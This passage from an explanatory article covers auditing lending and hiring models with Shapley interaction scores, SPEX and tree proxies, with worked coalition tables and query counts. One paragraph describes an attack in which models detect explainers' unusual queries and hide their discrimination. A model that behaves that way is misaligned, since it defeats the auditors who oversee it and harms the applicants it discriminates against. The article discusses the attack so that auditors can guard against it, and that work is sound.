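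When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP-IQ follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that took each. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe this path-dependent approach as the most widely used in practice, but warn that it can give different explanations for two equivalent trees.

The hidden penalty in the loan model shows how this happens. Suppose that 40 of 100 training applicants have both the postcode flag and the minority-language form, 40 have neither, 10 have only the flag and 10 have only the form. Two trees each subtract 30 points from anyone with both, but one splits on the flag first and the other on the form first. These are the coalition values for the penalty alone.

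| Features kept | Postcode asked first | Form asked first | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| postcode | −24 | −15 | −15 |
| form | −15 | −24 | −15 |
| both | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Joint effect of the pair | −3 | −3 | −12 |

The two trees rank the features differently, and in both the joint effect is only a quarter of its interventional size. An auditor looking for a combined rule should therefore ask for interventional scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for computing these scores, and its run time does not grow sharply as the trees get deeper.

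Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes the path-dependent version much faster by writing the Shapley interaction index in another way. In this form, the index is the pair's joint change averaged first over coalitions that include each feature outside the pair with probability p, and then over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the penalty that needs a, b and c, the joint change of a and b is −30 when c is present and 0 otherwise. Its average is −30p for a given p and −15 over all p, the same score as before. Eight fixed values of p are enough to reach the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

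The run times below are for one processor type and exclude graphics cards. The older method is the standard TreeSHAP code for pairs and TreeSHAP-IQ for triples.

| Model | Task | Older method | Quadrature-TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 1,000 trees | pairs, 100 people | 32.5 s | 2.4 s |
| California house prices, 1,000 trees | pairs, 100 districts | 59.6 s | 15.7 s |
| Clothing images, 10,000 trees | pairs, 100 images | over 600 s | 12.9 s |
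| Forest cover, 8,000 trees | triples, 1 record | 25.5 s | 0.96 s |

Interactions among three inputs still take a long time to compute for some models. On the large house-price model, both methods exceeded the 600-second limit for a single record. Access is a bigger obstacle for an outside auditor, because these algorithms need the trees themselves.

### Measuring the accuracy of an estimate

Without access to the internals, the auditor queries a sample of coalitions, which this literature calls masks, and fits a formula that predicts v(S) for the others. The usual test compares the predictions v̂(S) with the model's actual outputs on new masks that played no part in the fitting:

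R² = 1 − Σ [v̂(S) − v(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]²

where v̄ is the average output over the test masks. R² is the share of the variation in masked outputs that the estimate predicts. A perfect estimate scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The test masks usually keep each feature with probability one half, independently of the others.

### SPEX: masks that can be decoded

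Kang and colleagues built SPEX after their dividend algorithm failed on noisy outputs. It handles inputs with about 1,000 features. SPEX represents the coalition table with Fourier coefficients, one for each set of features. A coalition's score is the sum of these coefficients, with the sign flipped for each set that has an odd number of its features present. For the refused loan applicant, the coefficients are 60 for the empty set, −10 for income, 0 for the postcode, 7.5 for the form, and −7.5 for postcode and form together. With only the postcode present, the score is 60 − 10 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 65, as in the table.

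Kang and colleagues choose the masks in batches of 256 so that a transform of the model's outputs on each batch gives 256 sums, each adding the coefficients of many different sets. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.

To find out which set a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch with some features switched from present to absent or the reverse. Switching the postcode reverses the sign of the postcode-and-form coefficient. Switching income leaves it unchanged, and so does switching postcode and form together. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX chooses which features to switch using an error-correcting code, a tool from digital communications. For 1,000 features, it needs only 56 versions of each batch, compared with about 1,000 repetitions if features were switched one at a time. The code can also identify the set when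 noise has reversed some of the signs.

SPEX does all this for three independently chosen batches. When it decodes a coefficient in one batch, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the others, which may uncover further coefficients. The total for 1,000 features is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls. For 12 to 36 features it is 21,504, so with 14 features or fewer, filling the whole coalition table takes fewer calls.

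Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, questions about paragraphs (DROP) and questions that require several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two, and a placeholder replaced absent features. For the questions, v(S) measured how likely the language model was to still give its original answer. The table gives R² for SPEX, two single-feature methods and a method that fits all pairs of features. The Banzhaf value is like the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight.

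| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | too slow |

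Including interactions clearly helps, but on medium-length inputs, fitting all pairs does about as well as SPEX. On questions, every method leaves a large part of the variation unexplained. SHAP does far worse, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. This is not a fair test of SHAP, however, because completeness does not require Shapley values to predict outputs when half the words are missing.

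The interactions can also help auditors decide what to test. The language model Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8 percent of the time on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found that many words in the problem's last sentence, a warning that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This was surprising because the warning is a reason to leave the lever alone, which is the right answer. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent.

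SPEX can fail if the table does not have just a few large coefficients, and Kang and colleagues leave its theoretical analysis to future work. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) notes that the guarantee for their earlier dividend algorithm assumes randomly located interactions, whereas a lender's rule is more likely to combine related inputs. Large sets are also harder to decode. With the settings in the experiments, the basic decoder is certain to identify a set only if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A more elaborate decoder can sometimes do better.

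### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Tens of thousands of calls per decision is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten. It queries the model on uniformly random masks and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs from which features are present. The trees serve as a proxy for the model's coalition table. An exact algorithm then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients, and the method keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.

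This works because sets of features with large interactions tend to contain smaller sets that also have large interactions. When Butler and colleagues removed one feature from the set for each large coefficient, the smaller set also had a large coefficient more than 80 percent of the time. Trees are good at learning such patterns because they add features to a path one at a time.

The experiments covered the same three text tasks and a set of captioned images, with 60 to 512 features per input. The number of calls ranged from 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n, where n is the number of features, or about 4,900 to 19,700 calls for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than a linear model with one score per feature. With more calls, the linear model stopped improving and the gap widened.

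Trees did poorly in a simulation where ten random sets of five features had large Fourier coefficients but none of their subsets did. An exclusive-or has this structure, since its only nonzero coefficients are the average and the one for the full set.

Thies and colleagues also fit boosted trees to masked outputs, but their method, ProxySHAP, computes Shapley or Banzhaf interaction scores directly from the leaves. It then uses the same queries to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and adds these as a correction. The correction removes the trees' bias but adds noise, which grows with the number of features n and the interaction order k. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples among 100 features, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 queries.

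Researchers tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX when given few queries, and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, when given many. They measured error against exact interaction scores, which they could compute for small inputs and for some larger models such as trees. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree proxy, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on other types of model.

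Without the correction, a tree proxy gives a score of exactly zero to any set of features that never appears together on a path. A zero can therefore mean either that the model has no such interaction or that the trees failed to learn it.

### How a good score can hide a rule

Suppose a lender's model has 25 inputs. Compared with a single reference case, 15 of them each add 20 points to an applicant's score. Another five together subtract 30 points, but only when all five are kept at the applicant's values. A uniformly random mask keeps all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

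An estimate that gets the 15 ordinary inputs exactly right but leaves out the rule is off by 30 points in 1 mask out of 32, so its mean squared error is 900/32, or about 28. The variance of the masked outputs is about 1,527, nearly all of it from the ordinary inputs, so R² is 1 − 28/1,527, or 0.98. Yet the estimate is 30 points too high for the one coalition that describes the real applicant.

The table repeats the calculation for rules of other sizes. Its last two columns compare uniform masks with stratified masks. A stratified mask comes from choosing a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a random coalition of that size. It keeps k given features with probability 1/(k + 1).

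| Features in the rule | Uniform masks that trigger it | R² without the rule | Uniform masks for 100 triggers | Stratified masks for 100 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.87 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.93 | 800 | 400 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.98 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

The fitting methods have the same difficulty. With 25 inputs, the largest budget in the ProxySPEX experiments would be 929 masks, and about 29 of them would trigger the five-feature rule. The rule's Fourier expansion has 32 coefficients of 0.94 points each, compared with 10 points for each ordinary input. A method that keeps only the largest coefficients can easily drop the rule's coefficients.

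A guarantee would have to limit the error on the coalition where the estimate is worst. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) proves that if an estimate is within ε of the true value for every coalition, its Shapley values are within 2ε and its interaction scores for k features are within 2^k ε. In this example ε is 30 points, so a pair's score could be off by up to 120 points. An auditor with black-box access cannot measure ε without filling in the table.

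### Queries that expose a rare rule

The auditor already knows the applicant's real output, so comparing it with the estimate for the full coalition requires no further model runs. Here the two differ by 30 points, which shows that the estimate is missing something. Shapley values and Faith-Shap pass this check by construction, so passing it is not evidence that they are accurate.

Stratified masks give the fitting method more examples of the rule. *SHAP-IQ* goes further by querying all of the smallest and largest coalitions, as far as the budget allows, and sampling the rest by size. But stratified test masks don't fix the overall score, because they also increase the variation from the ordinary inputs. R² in the example stays at 0.98. The auditor should check the errors separately for each coalition size. The average error is less than half a point among masks that keep 12 of the 25 features,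 but 24 points among those that keep 24.

That pattern suggests searching near the full coalition. Removing each feature separately takes 25 queries, and the score rises by 30 when any of the five features in the rule is removed. Removing each pair takes another 300 queries and shows that the five act jointly, since removing two of them raises the score no more than removing one. To confirm that the penalty needs all five, the auditor can query all 32 combinations of them while keeping the other features. The earlier steps already cover half of these, so the whole search takes 342 queries, including the applicant's own. The auditor can then repeat the last step with other features replaced to see whether the rule depends on them, which takes up to 32 queries each time.

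For the Rotterdam model, removing single features takes 315 queries and removing pairs takes 49,455. An auditor who can't test every pair can test only pairs of features that each changed the output when removed alone, or pairs identified using a proxy. If the reference data contain 100 cases, these query counts are 100 times larger.

This shortcut fails for rules with exceptions, such as the earlier penalty for having a and c but neither b nor d. If the applicant has all four, removing any one of them changes nothing, and the penalty appears only when b and d are both removed. The 300 pair queries would detect it, but a rule with three exceptions would take 2,300 more queries to remove every triple.

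## How often these methods find criteria that are known to be there

An attribution method can fit a model's masked outputs well and still miss a criterion the model uses. A more direct test is to plant a criterion in a model, or measure one independently, and check whether the method reports it.

Such experiments can test whether a method confirms a criterion that someone suspected, discovers one that nobody suspected, or clears a model that has none. Success at one does not imply success at the others. For example, a method that always reported the postcode as a criterion would confirm every correct suspicion about postcodes, but it would discover nothing else and clear no model. Most experiments test confirmation. Fewer test discovery, mainly on small synthetic functions and images, and there is the least evidence about clearing a model. None of these experiments used a lender's or an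 employer's deployed model.

### Planted joint effects in synthetic functions

Interaction indices get their best results on functions written by a researcher, whose joint effects are therefore known. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, used eight such functions, each with eight inputs. In one, x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, only the third and fourth inputs act jointly, and in another no inputs do. Oh trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on 3,000 noisy records from each function, scored all 28 pairs of inputs for 20 cases, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

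Precision in the table is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that are true pairs, where k is the number of true pairs. The false pair score is the largest score for any pair with no joint effect in the function, measured in standard deviations of the model's output.

| Model | Precision, k-SII | Precision, TreeSHAP-IQ | False pair score, k-SII | False pair score, TreeSHAP-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
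| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | – | 0.022 | – |

The false scores are small. In the loan model, 0.04 standard deviations would be about 0.6 points, while the hidden pair scores −7.5 when all eight applicants serve as reference data. Some of the false scores may be correct, because a random forest can learn small joint effects that the original function lacks, and a faithful method should report them. When Oh applied k-SII to the functions themselves instead of trained models, precision was 1 and the false scores were zero.

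The true pairs ranked first for every function and every model when the scores were averaged over cases. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure of how strongly features interact across a whole dataset, had a precision of 0.54 on the boosted trees and 0.15 on the neural networks.

An auditor would face a harder task than Oh did. Oh could query all 256 coalitions because there were only eight inputs, and the inputs were independent in all but one of the functions. The precision measure also requires knowing the number of true pairs.

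Even a correct pair score does not tell an auditor how the two features act. Suppose one lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and another approves only people with both. In the reference data, half of the people have a high income and half have a guarantor, independently. For an applicant with both, the first lender's model gives the pair a score of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because either feature is enough and the second adds nothing. For an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the second lender's model also gives 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, but here the applicant is rejected whatever their income because they have no guarantor.

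Oh found that a feature's own score and its pair score never distinguished these two situations. Adding the combined score of all the other features raised k-SII's accuracy at identifying how a feature acts from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

### Confirming a suspicion

An auditor who suspects particular inputs can test them directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* started with sex, race and being over 40. It trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset of US census records, treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a successful job application, and audited 14,653 decisions. Giving everyone the privileged group's values for the three inputs changed 8.0 percent of the decisions.

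The paper then reports a test of which signals pick out the changed decisions. The AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a changed decision above an unchanged one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in score when the protected inputs change | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged population group | 0.672 |
| Protected inputs' share of all attribution | 0.265 |

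The attribution share did worse than guessing because it doesn't account for how close a decision was. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 50 points and approves at 60. One applicant loses 4 points to protected inputs and 1 point to everything else, and scores 45. The protected share is 80 percent, but restoring the 4 points would not change the decision. Another applicant loses the same 4 points, gains 13 from other features and scores 59. The protected share is 24 percent, but restoring the 4 points would raise the score to 63 and the loan would be approved.

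This result counts against the share but not against group scores in general. In a model with a linear score, the change in score equals the sum of the protected inputs' Shapley values when the privileged values are the reference case. A group score in points would therefore have worked as well as the best signal in the table. That signal had an unfair advantage, because the paper uses the same comparison to compute the signal and to define a changed decision. An auditor who has made the two queries already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need a ranking to find them.

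The paper's itemised explanations are less reliable than its test. Changing the protected inputs raised one rejected applicant's score from 28.1 to 66.3. The explanation attributed 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of only 21.5 of the 38 points. The explanations use a linear approximation of the model, while the test queries the model itself.

Auditors can also suspect that a model relied on a piece of evidence it should have ignored. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that choose a tool and its settings based on a prompt. The prompt mixes authorised evidence with material the agent should not rely on, such as an outdated record. They built 450 tasks with eight pieces of evidence each, labelled the unauthorised pieces that competed with the right answer, and ran four models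 on all 256 subsets of each task's evidence.

Averaged over coalitions, the unauthorised pieces accounted for 2.7 percentage points more of the strength of the 50 largest interactions than they would under random labels. Near the full prompt, the difference was −0.4 points, so the signal had almost disappeared.

In one task, for example, a traveller's current request was for two bags, and an old preference was for four. With the full prompt, the model chose two. It chose four when the current request was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. The old preference changed the model's choice only when the current request was missing, so its average effect over coalitions can be high even though it had no effect on the actual decision.

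The excess may not reflect a lack of authority. When Liao and colleagues compared the unauthorised pieces only with other evidence that competed with the right answer, the excess was −1.8 points. They also tested whether, after removing one piece of valid evidence, removing the unauthorised pieces too would change the agent's action, and it did in 24.6 percent of comparisons. The size of the change in the model's score, a simpler signal, predicted these changes better than the interaction share did, with an AUC of 0.849 compared with 0.813. Using both together gave an AUC of 0.868.

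Their clearest evidence comes from a direct query test. They kept a statement's wording the same and changed only its label, from a trusted source to an untrusted one. This changed the action in 5.4 percent of cases when the statement competed with the right answer, and in 1.7 percent when it supported that answer.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) planted criteria in image models by training them on unbalanced data. In their face dataset, 90 percent of the training images showed blond women or non-blond men, so a model trained to recognise hair colour could rely on signs of gender. The accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups was 24 to 28 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 after training on nearly balanced data.

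Their method compares heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed, from three models: the audited one, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected attribute. It then groups images, rather than features, with similar patterns. Across five datasets, the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the model's errors. However, covering the regions that the method linked to the planted criterion had weak and inconsistent effects, while covering the regions linked to the real task clearly reduced accuracy. The method is therefore better at finding images on which the model fails than at showing which parts of an image the model uses. It also needs labels for the suspected attribute in advance.

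Two studies tested whether explanations help someone judge a suspected bias. In a small study of hate speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some explanations, including occlusion, helped people recognise biased predictions. Occlusion removes parts of the text and records the change in output. People did better when they saw only the size of each effect than when they also saw its direction.

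*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) used a language model in place of human judges to decide whether a text classifier had learned from toxic comments. The language model was given a list of the classifier's most important internal features, extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many simpler parts. The language model's judgments improved as the list grew from one feature to five, but they may differ from a human auditor's.

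### Discovering what nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe or a background blur) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85 percent of them into the affected class, and as clean if it moved at most 10 percent.

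The heatmaps came from four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, none of which used coalitions. They generally marked a tag or stripe when the image contained one. But an auditor who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one, where the heatmap has no tag to mark. The approved loan applicant (1,0,1), who has no postcode flag, posed the same problem. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

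Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on a planted signal. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, unaware | Faulty model, aware | Clean model, unaware | Clean model, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
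| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made unaware participants less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but their median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only aware participants who were given concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, so they cannot reveal a concept that the user has not thought of.

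A reply later the same year showed that heatmaps contain more information than people notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models for each planted signal, using images of simple shapes, and then trained a classifier to tell whether a heatmap came from a faulty or a clean model. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 84 to 90 percent on images from the affected class that did not contain the signal.

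An auditor could not use this classifier to discover unknown criteria. It learned from 70 faulty models that all relied on the same signal and 70 clean ones, while an auditor usually has one model and no labelled examples of the fault. The result does show that the people in the earlier study could have failed even though the heatmaps contained a clue.

Interaction scores appear to have found at least one criterion that a model used. In the robbery case from *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, the victim's occupation, "a judge", had an effect of 0.19 on the model's output by itself. Its joint effect with the phrases "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the victim became a volunteer. The direct queries then confirmed that occupation could change the verdict. But nobody planted this bias or has a complete list of the criteria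 the model uses, so the study cannot show how many the scores missed.

Oh's search over all 28 pairs also did not require suspecting a criterion in advance. It is the strongest evidence that interaction scores can discover a criterion, but it covers only eight inputs.

### Clearing a model

To clear a model, an auditor needs a method that gives low scores when the criterion is absent and rarely when it is present. In Oh's function without joint effects, the largest pair score under k-SII averaged 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations, depending on the type of model. A cut-off somewhat above that would have cleared most of these models of large pair effects, but not of rules that combine three or more features in ways the pair scores miss.

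Heatmaps did much worse. Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to models that relied on the tag and to models that ignored it. They then scored how closely each heatmap resembled one that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. These are the results for Integrated Gradients.

| Task | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
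| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the heatmaps barely distinguish clean models from faulty ones. With the plain gradient, the clean models' heatmaps resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than the faulty models' did (0.71), so an auditor could easily mistake a clean model for a faulty one. However, the similarity measure is crude. In a test by Cardozo and colleagues, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on it, close to the 1 that a perfect explanation received.

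The opposite mistake is to clear a model because a score is near zero. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of one layer into 32,768 features, and a simple classifier to predict from those features whether a film review was positive. SHAP then scored how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction.

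Xie and Al-Moubayed then used 100 pairs of original and edited sentences, so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing a clear opinion, SHAP identified the internal features that had changed with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the one word that expressed an opinion, the AUC was 0.520, barely better than guessing. GPT-2's output still moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so that none stands out. If so, low scores for every feature would be weak evidence that nothing had an effect.

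Agreement between methods does not make it safer to rely on a low score. When the classifier was a small neural network, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's scores correlated at only 0.28 with the measured size of the effect of changing each feature inside GPT-2, and their correlation with the effect's direction was not reliably different from zero. Part of this gap may arise because SHAP explained the added classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's output. An auditor who explains a stand-in for the deployed model has the same problem.

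### Unequal outcomes and the use of race

A low score for race can be correct even when a model's decisions differ sharply between racial groups. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a small network on the Adult data with race as an input. Race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010 log-odds, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet in a sample of 500 people, one racial group received favourable predictions at 0.564 times the rate of the other. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions indirectly, through other inputs that correlate with it.

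A rough calculation supports them. About 15 percent of the people in the data are not white. If being non-white shifted the log-odds of a favourable prediction by a fixed amount, an average importance of 0.010 would correspond to a shift of about 0.04. That would change the odds by about 4 percent, which is far too little to explain the gap. An average can still hide a large effect on a few people, so the auditor should also look at individual scores and query the network with only race changed.

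The tool's discrimination score measures how uncertain the prediction is after averaging over different values of the protected attributes. A model that gave everyone a 50 percent chance, whatever their race, sex, age or country, would therefore get the maximum score. So the tool's finding that protected attributes matter for 96 percent of the sample does not establish that they do. All these results also describe the tool's own network, not a model in use.

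The low importance of race is compatible with the unequal outcomes because attributions and outcome disparities measure different things. An interventional attribution for race measures how the output changes when only the race input changes. An outcome disparity is a difference between the decisions that two population groups receive. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 50 + 20I, where I is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, approves anyone who reaches 60, and never sees race. If 80 percent of one population group and 40 percent of another have a high income, their approval rates are 80 and 40 percent. An attribution correctly gives race a score of zero, and no way of grouping the features would change that. The auditor has to count the decisions for each group to find the disparity. Whether the disparity is lawful depends partly on whether the lender can justify its use of income.

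A model can also use a hidden criterion without producing unequal outcomes. In the loan model with the hidden penalty, suppose 100 applicants use the standard form, none live in flagged postcodes, and 50 have a high income. Those 50 get the loan. Another 100 use the minority-language form, and 80 of them have a high income, but 30 of the 80 live in flagged postcodes. The model refuses those 30 because of the penalty and approves the other 50, so the approval rates are equal.

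## Carrying out an audit step by step

A lender can apply a hidden rule and still approve two groups at equal rates, so an auditor who only compares approval rates may miss the rule. The procedure below uses attribution scores to find combinations of features worth testing, then tests them with direct queries. The example is again the refused applicant (1,1,1), who has a high income and a flagged postcode and used the minority-language form. This applicant scores 55, and approval requires 60.

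### Stating the suspicion

Before the first query, the auditor needs to state the claim precisely enough to name an output that would prove it wrong. "The model is unfair to language minorities" is too vague because it doesn't specify an input or an effect. A testable version would be "For this applicant, adding the postcode flag lowers the score by at least 5 points if the form is in a minority language, and does not lower it if the form is standard." Five points is the applicant's distance from approval.

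An auditor with no particular suspicion can start from the claim that no two inputs have a joint effect of 5 points or more on this applicant's score, and look for a counterexample. The claim needs a minimum size because a trained model also fits noise, so it has some interaction between nearly every pair of features even when the data have none (Gao and Sun, 2026, *Beyond Interaction Scores*).

### Setting up the queries

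The auditor should choose the reference data, submit raw applications for the company's own software to encode, and ask for scores as well as decisions, because a feature can change the score without changing the decision. For example, a low-income applicant with the minority-language form is refused with or without the postcode flag, although the flag lowers the score from 50 to 35. An auditor who can see only decisions should therefore test applicants on both sides of the threshold.

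Submitting the same application twice shows whether the model gives stable answers. If the two scores differ, the auditor should ask for a fixed version of the model, or repeat every query and average the results. The auditor should also resubmit some past applications. If the scores don't match the company's records, the auditor may be examining a different model from the one that made the decisions.

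A matching record does not rule out deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real data but appeared harmless when explained with LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model with unusual mixtures of feature values, which a model can learn to detect and treat differently. As one safeguard, the auditor can find past applicants who differ in only one or two inputs and compare the scores they actually received. If the differences in score contradict the results of the audit's queries, the auditor should stop relying on query access and take the discrepancy to the company or the regulator.

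### Computing the scores and varying the settings

Using (0,0,0) as the reference case, the auditor fills in the loan model's coalition table with eight queries. Before interpreting the Shapley values (20 for income, 0 for the postcode and −15 for the form), the auditor should check whether their sums reproduce the table. The sums don't match four of the eight entries, so the auditor moves on to the dividends, where the only joint effect is −30 for postcode and form.

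The auditor then changes one setting at a time.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Partition: group the form with income, not the postcode | Form's group scores −15 | Form's group scores 5 |
| Reference case: (0,0,1) instead of (0,0,0) | Postcode 0, form −15 | Postcode −15, form 0 |
| Order of k-SII: pairs as well as single features | Postcode 0, form −15 | Postcode 15, form 0, pair −30 |
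| Order of k-SII: triples as well as pairs | Pair −30 | Pair −30 |

None of this requires a new query here, because the eight outputs cover every possible applicant. With a larger model, the auditor would need to build a second table for a second reference case.

Scores that change are a reason to investigate, but they do not necessarily contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey suggest that the auditor first check that both results explain the same output with the same features, then compare the value functions and reference data, and finally measure the sampling error with a larger query budget. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. In the second row of the table, the reference cases differ, so both results are correct. The auditor should report both and keep postcode and form on the list of suspected features.

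If nothing changes and every joint effect is below the limit, the auditor has no evidence of a problem yet, but the model may still have one. The next step is to query features with scores near zero.

### Testing a joint effect with paired queries

To test the −30, the auditor switches the postcode flag off and on, once with each form, and leaves everything else alone.

| Income | Form | Score without flag | Score with flag | Change |
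|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minority-language | 70 | 55 | −15 |
| High | Standard | 70 | 85 | +15 |
| Low | Minority-language | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Low | Standard | 50 | 65 | +15 |

The first two rows confirm the statement about this applicant. The flag subtracts 15 points with one form and adds 15 with the other, and the difference between these changes, −30, is the dividend. The last two rows show that the rule does not depend on income.

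The numbers in the first two rows were already in the coalition table, but these rows are a separate test because the paired queries keep the applicant's own income. The dividend was calculated from outputs in which income had its reference value, so it described applicants with a low income. Suppose the lender applied the penalty only to people with a low income. The dividend for postcode and form would still be −30, but the flag would add 15 points for this applicant with either form. The auditor would then have to drop the claim about this decision and look for the third feature that switches the penalty off. The dividend for all three features would be +30, which points to income.

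Next, the auditor repeats the four queries for other real applicants. If the changes are always −15 and +15, the auditor can describe a rule and say which applicants it held for. If the changes vary, some other feature probably affects them.

Gao and Sun set a stricter standard for calling an interaction real. They train two models on separate halves of the training data and keep an interaction only if the second model reproduces enough of the first one's pattern. On French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78 percent of the strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3 percent of the fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region. This test is useful for deciding which interactions to build into a new model, but an audit of a deployed model does not need it. If an insurer had deployed the first model, its customers would have paid prices that depended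 partly on vehicle age and region together, whether or not another model would have learned the same interaction.

### Querying where the scores are near zero

The coalition table for the approved applicant (1,0,1) does not show the penalty, because neither the applicant nor the reference case has a postcode flag. An auditor can detect the penalty with a single query that adds the flag.

For each feature with a score near zero, the auditor should try values from real applications that differ from both the applicant's and the reference case's. Two features can also cancel each other's effects or matter only when both change, so the auditor should change some features in pairs, and can start with pairs that might together stand in for a protected attribute. If the output changes by more than the limit, the auditor writes this down as a new suspicion and repeats the procedure. If the output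 stays the same, the auditor records which values were tried, since others might still have an effect.

### What the queries cost

Testing every pair of features directly takes fewer model calls than an auditor might expect. For one applicant and one reference case, the auditor needs the applicant's own score and the scores with each feature replaced and with each pair replaced. Those scores give every pair's joint effect at the applicant's own values, so the auditor doesn't need to confirm the effects separately. The last column below uses the range of model-call counts from the ProxySPEX experiments, in which trees learned to predict the masked outputs.

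| Features | All pairs directly | Full coalition table | Estimate from a tree proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | – |
| 20 | 211 | 1,048,576 | about 170–690 |
| 315 | 49,771 | a 95-digit number | about 5,200–20,900 |

With 20 features, an auditor who is looking for pairs has little reason to estimate, because testing every pair directly takes only 21,100 queries for 100 applicants. With 315 features, an estimate followed by four queries for each of the 50 strongest pairs would take about 5,400 to 21,100 queries per applicant. That is between a ninth and less than half of what testing every pair would take, but the true pair may not be among the 50. An estimate can also suggest larger combinations, which a direct search for pairs may not identify.

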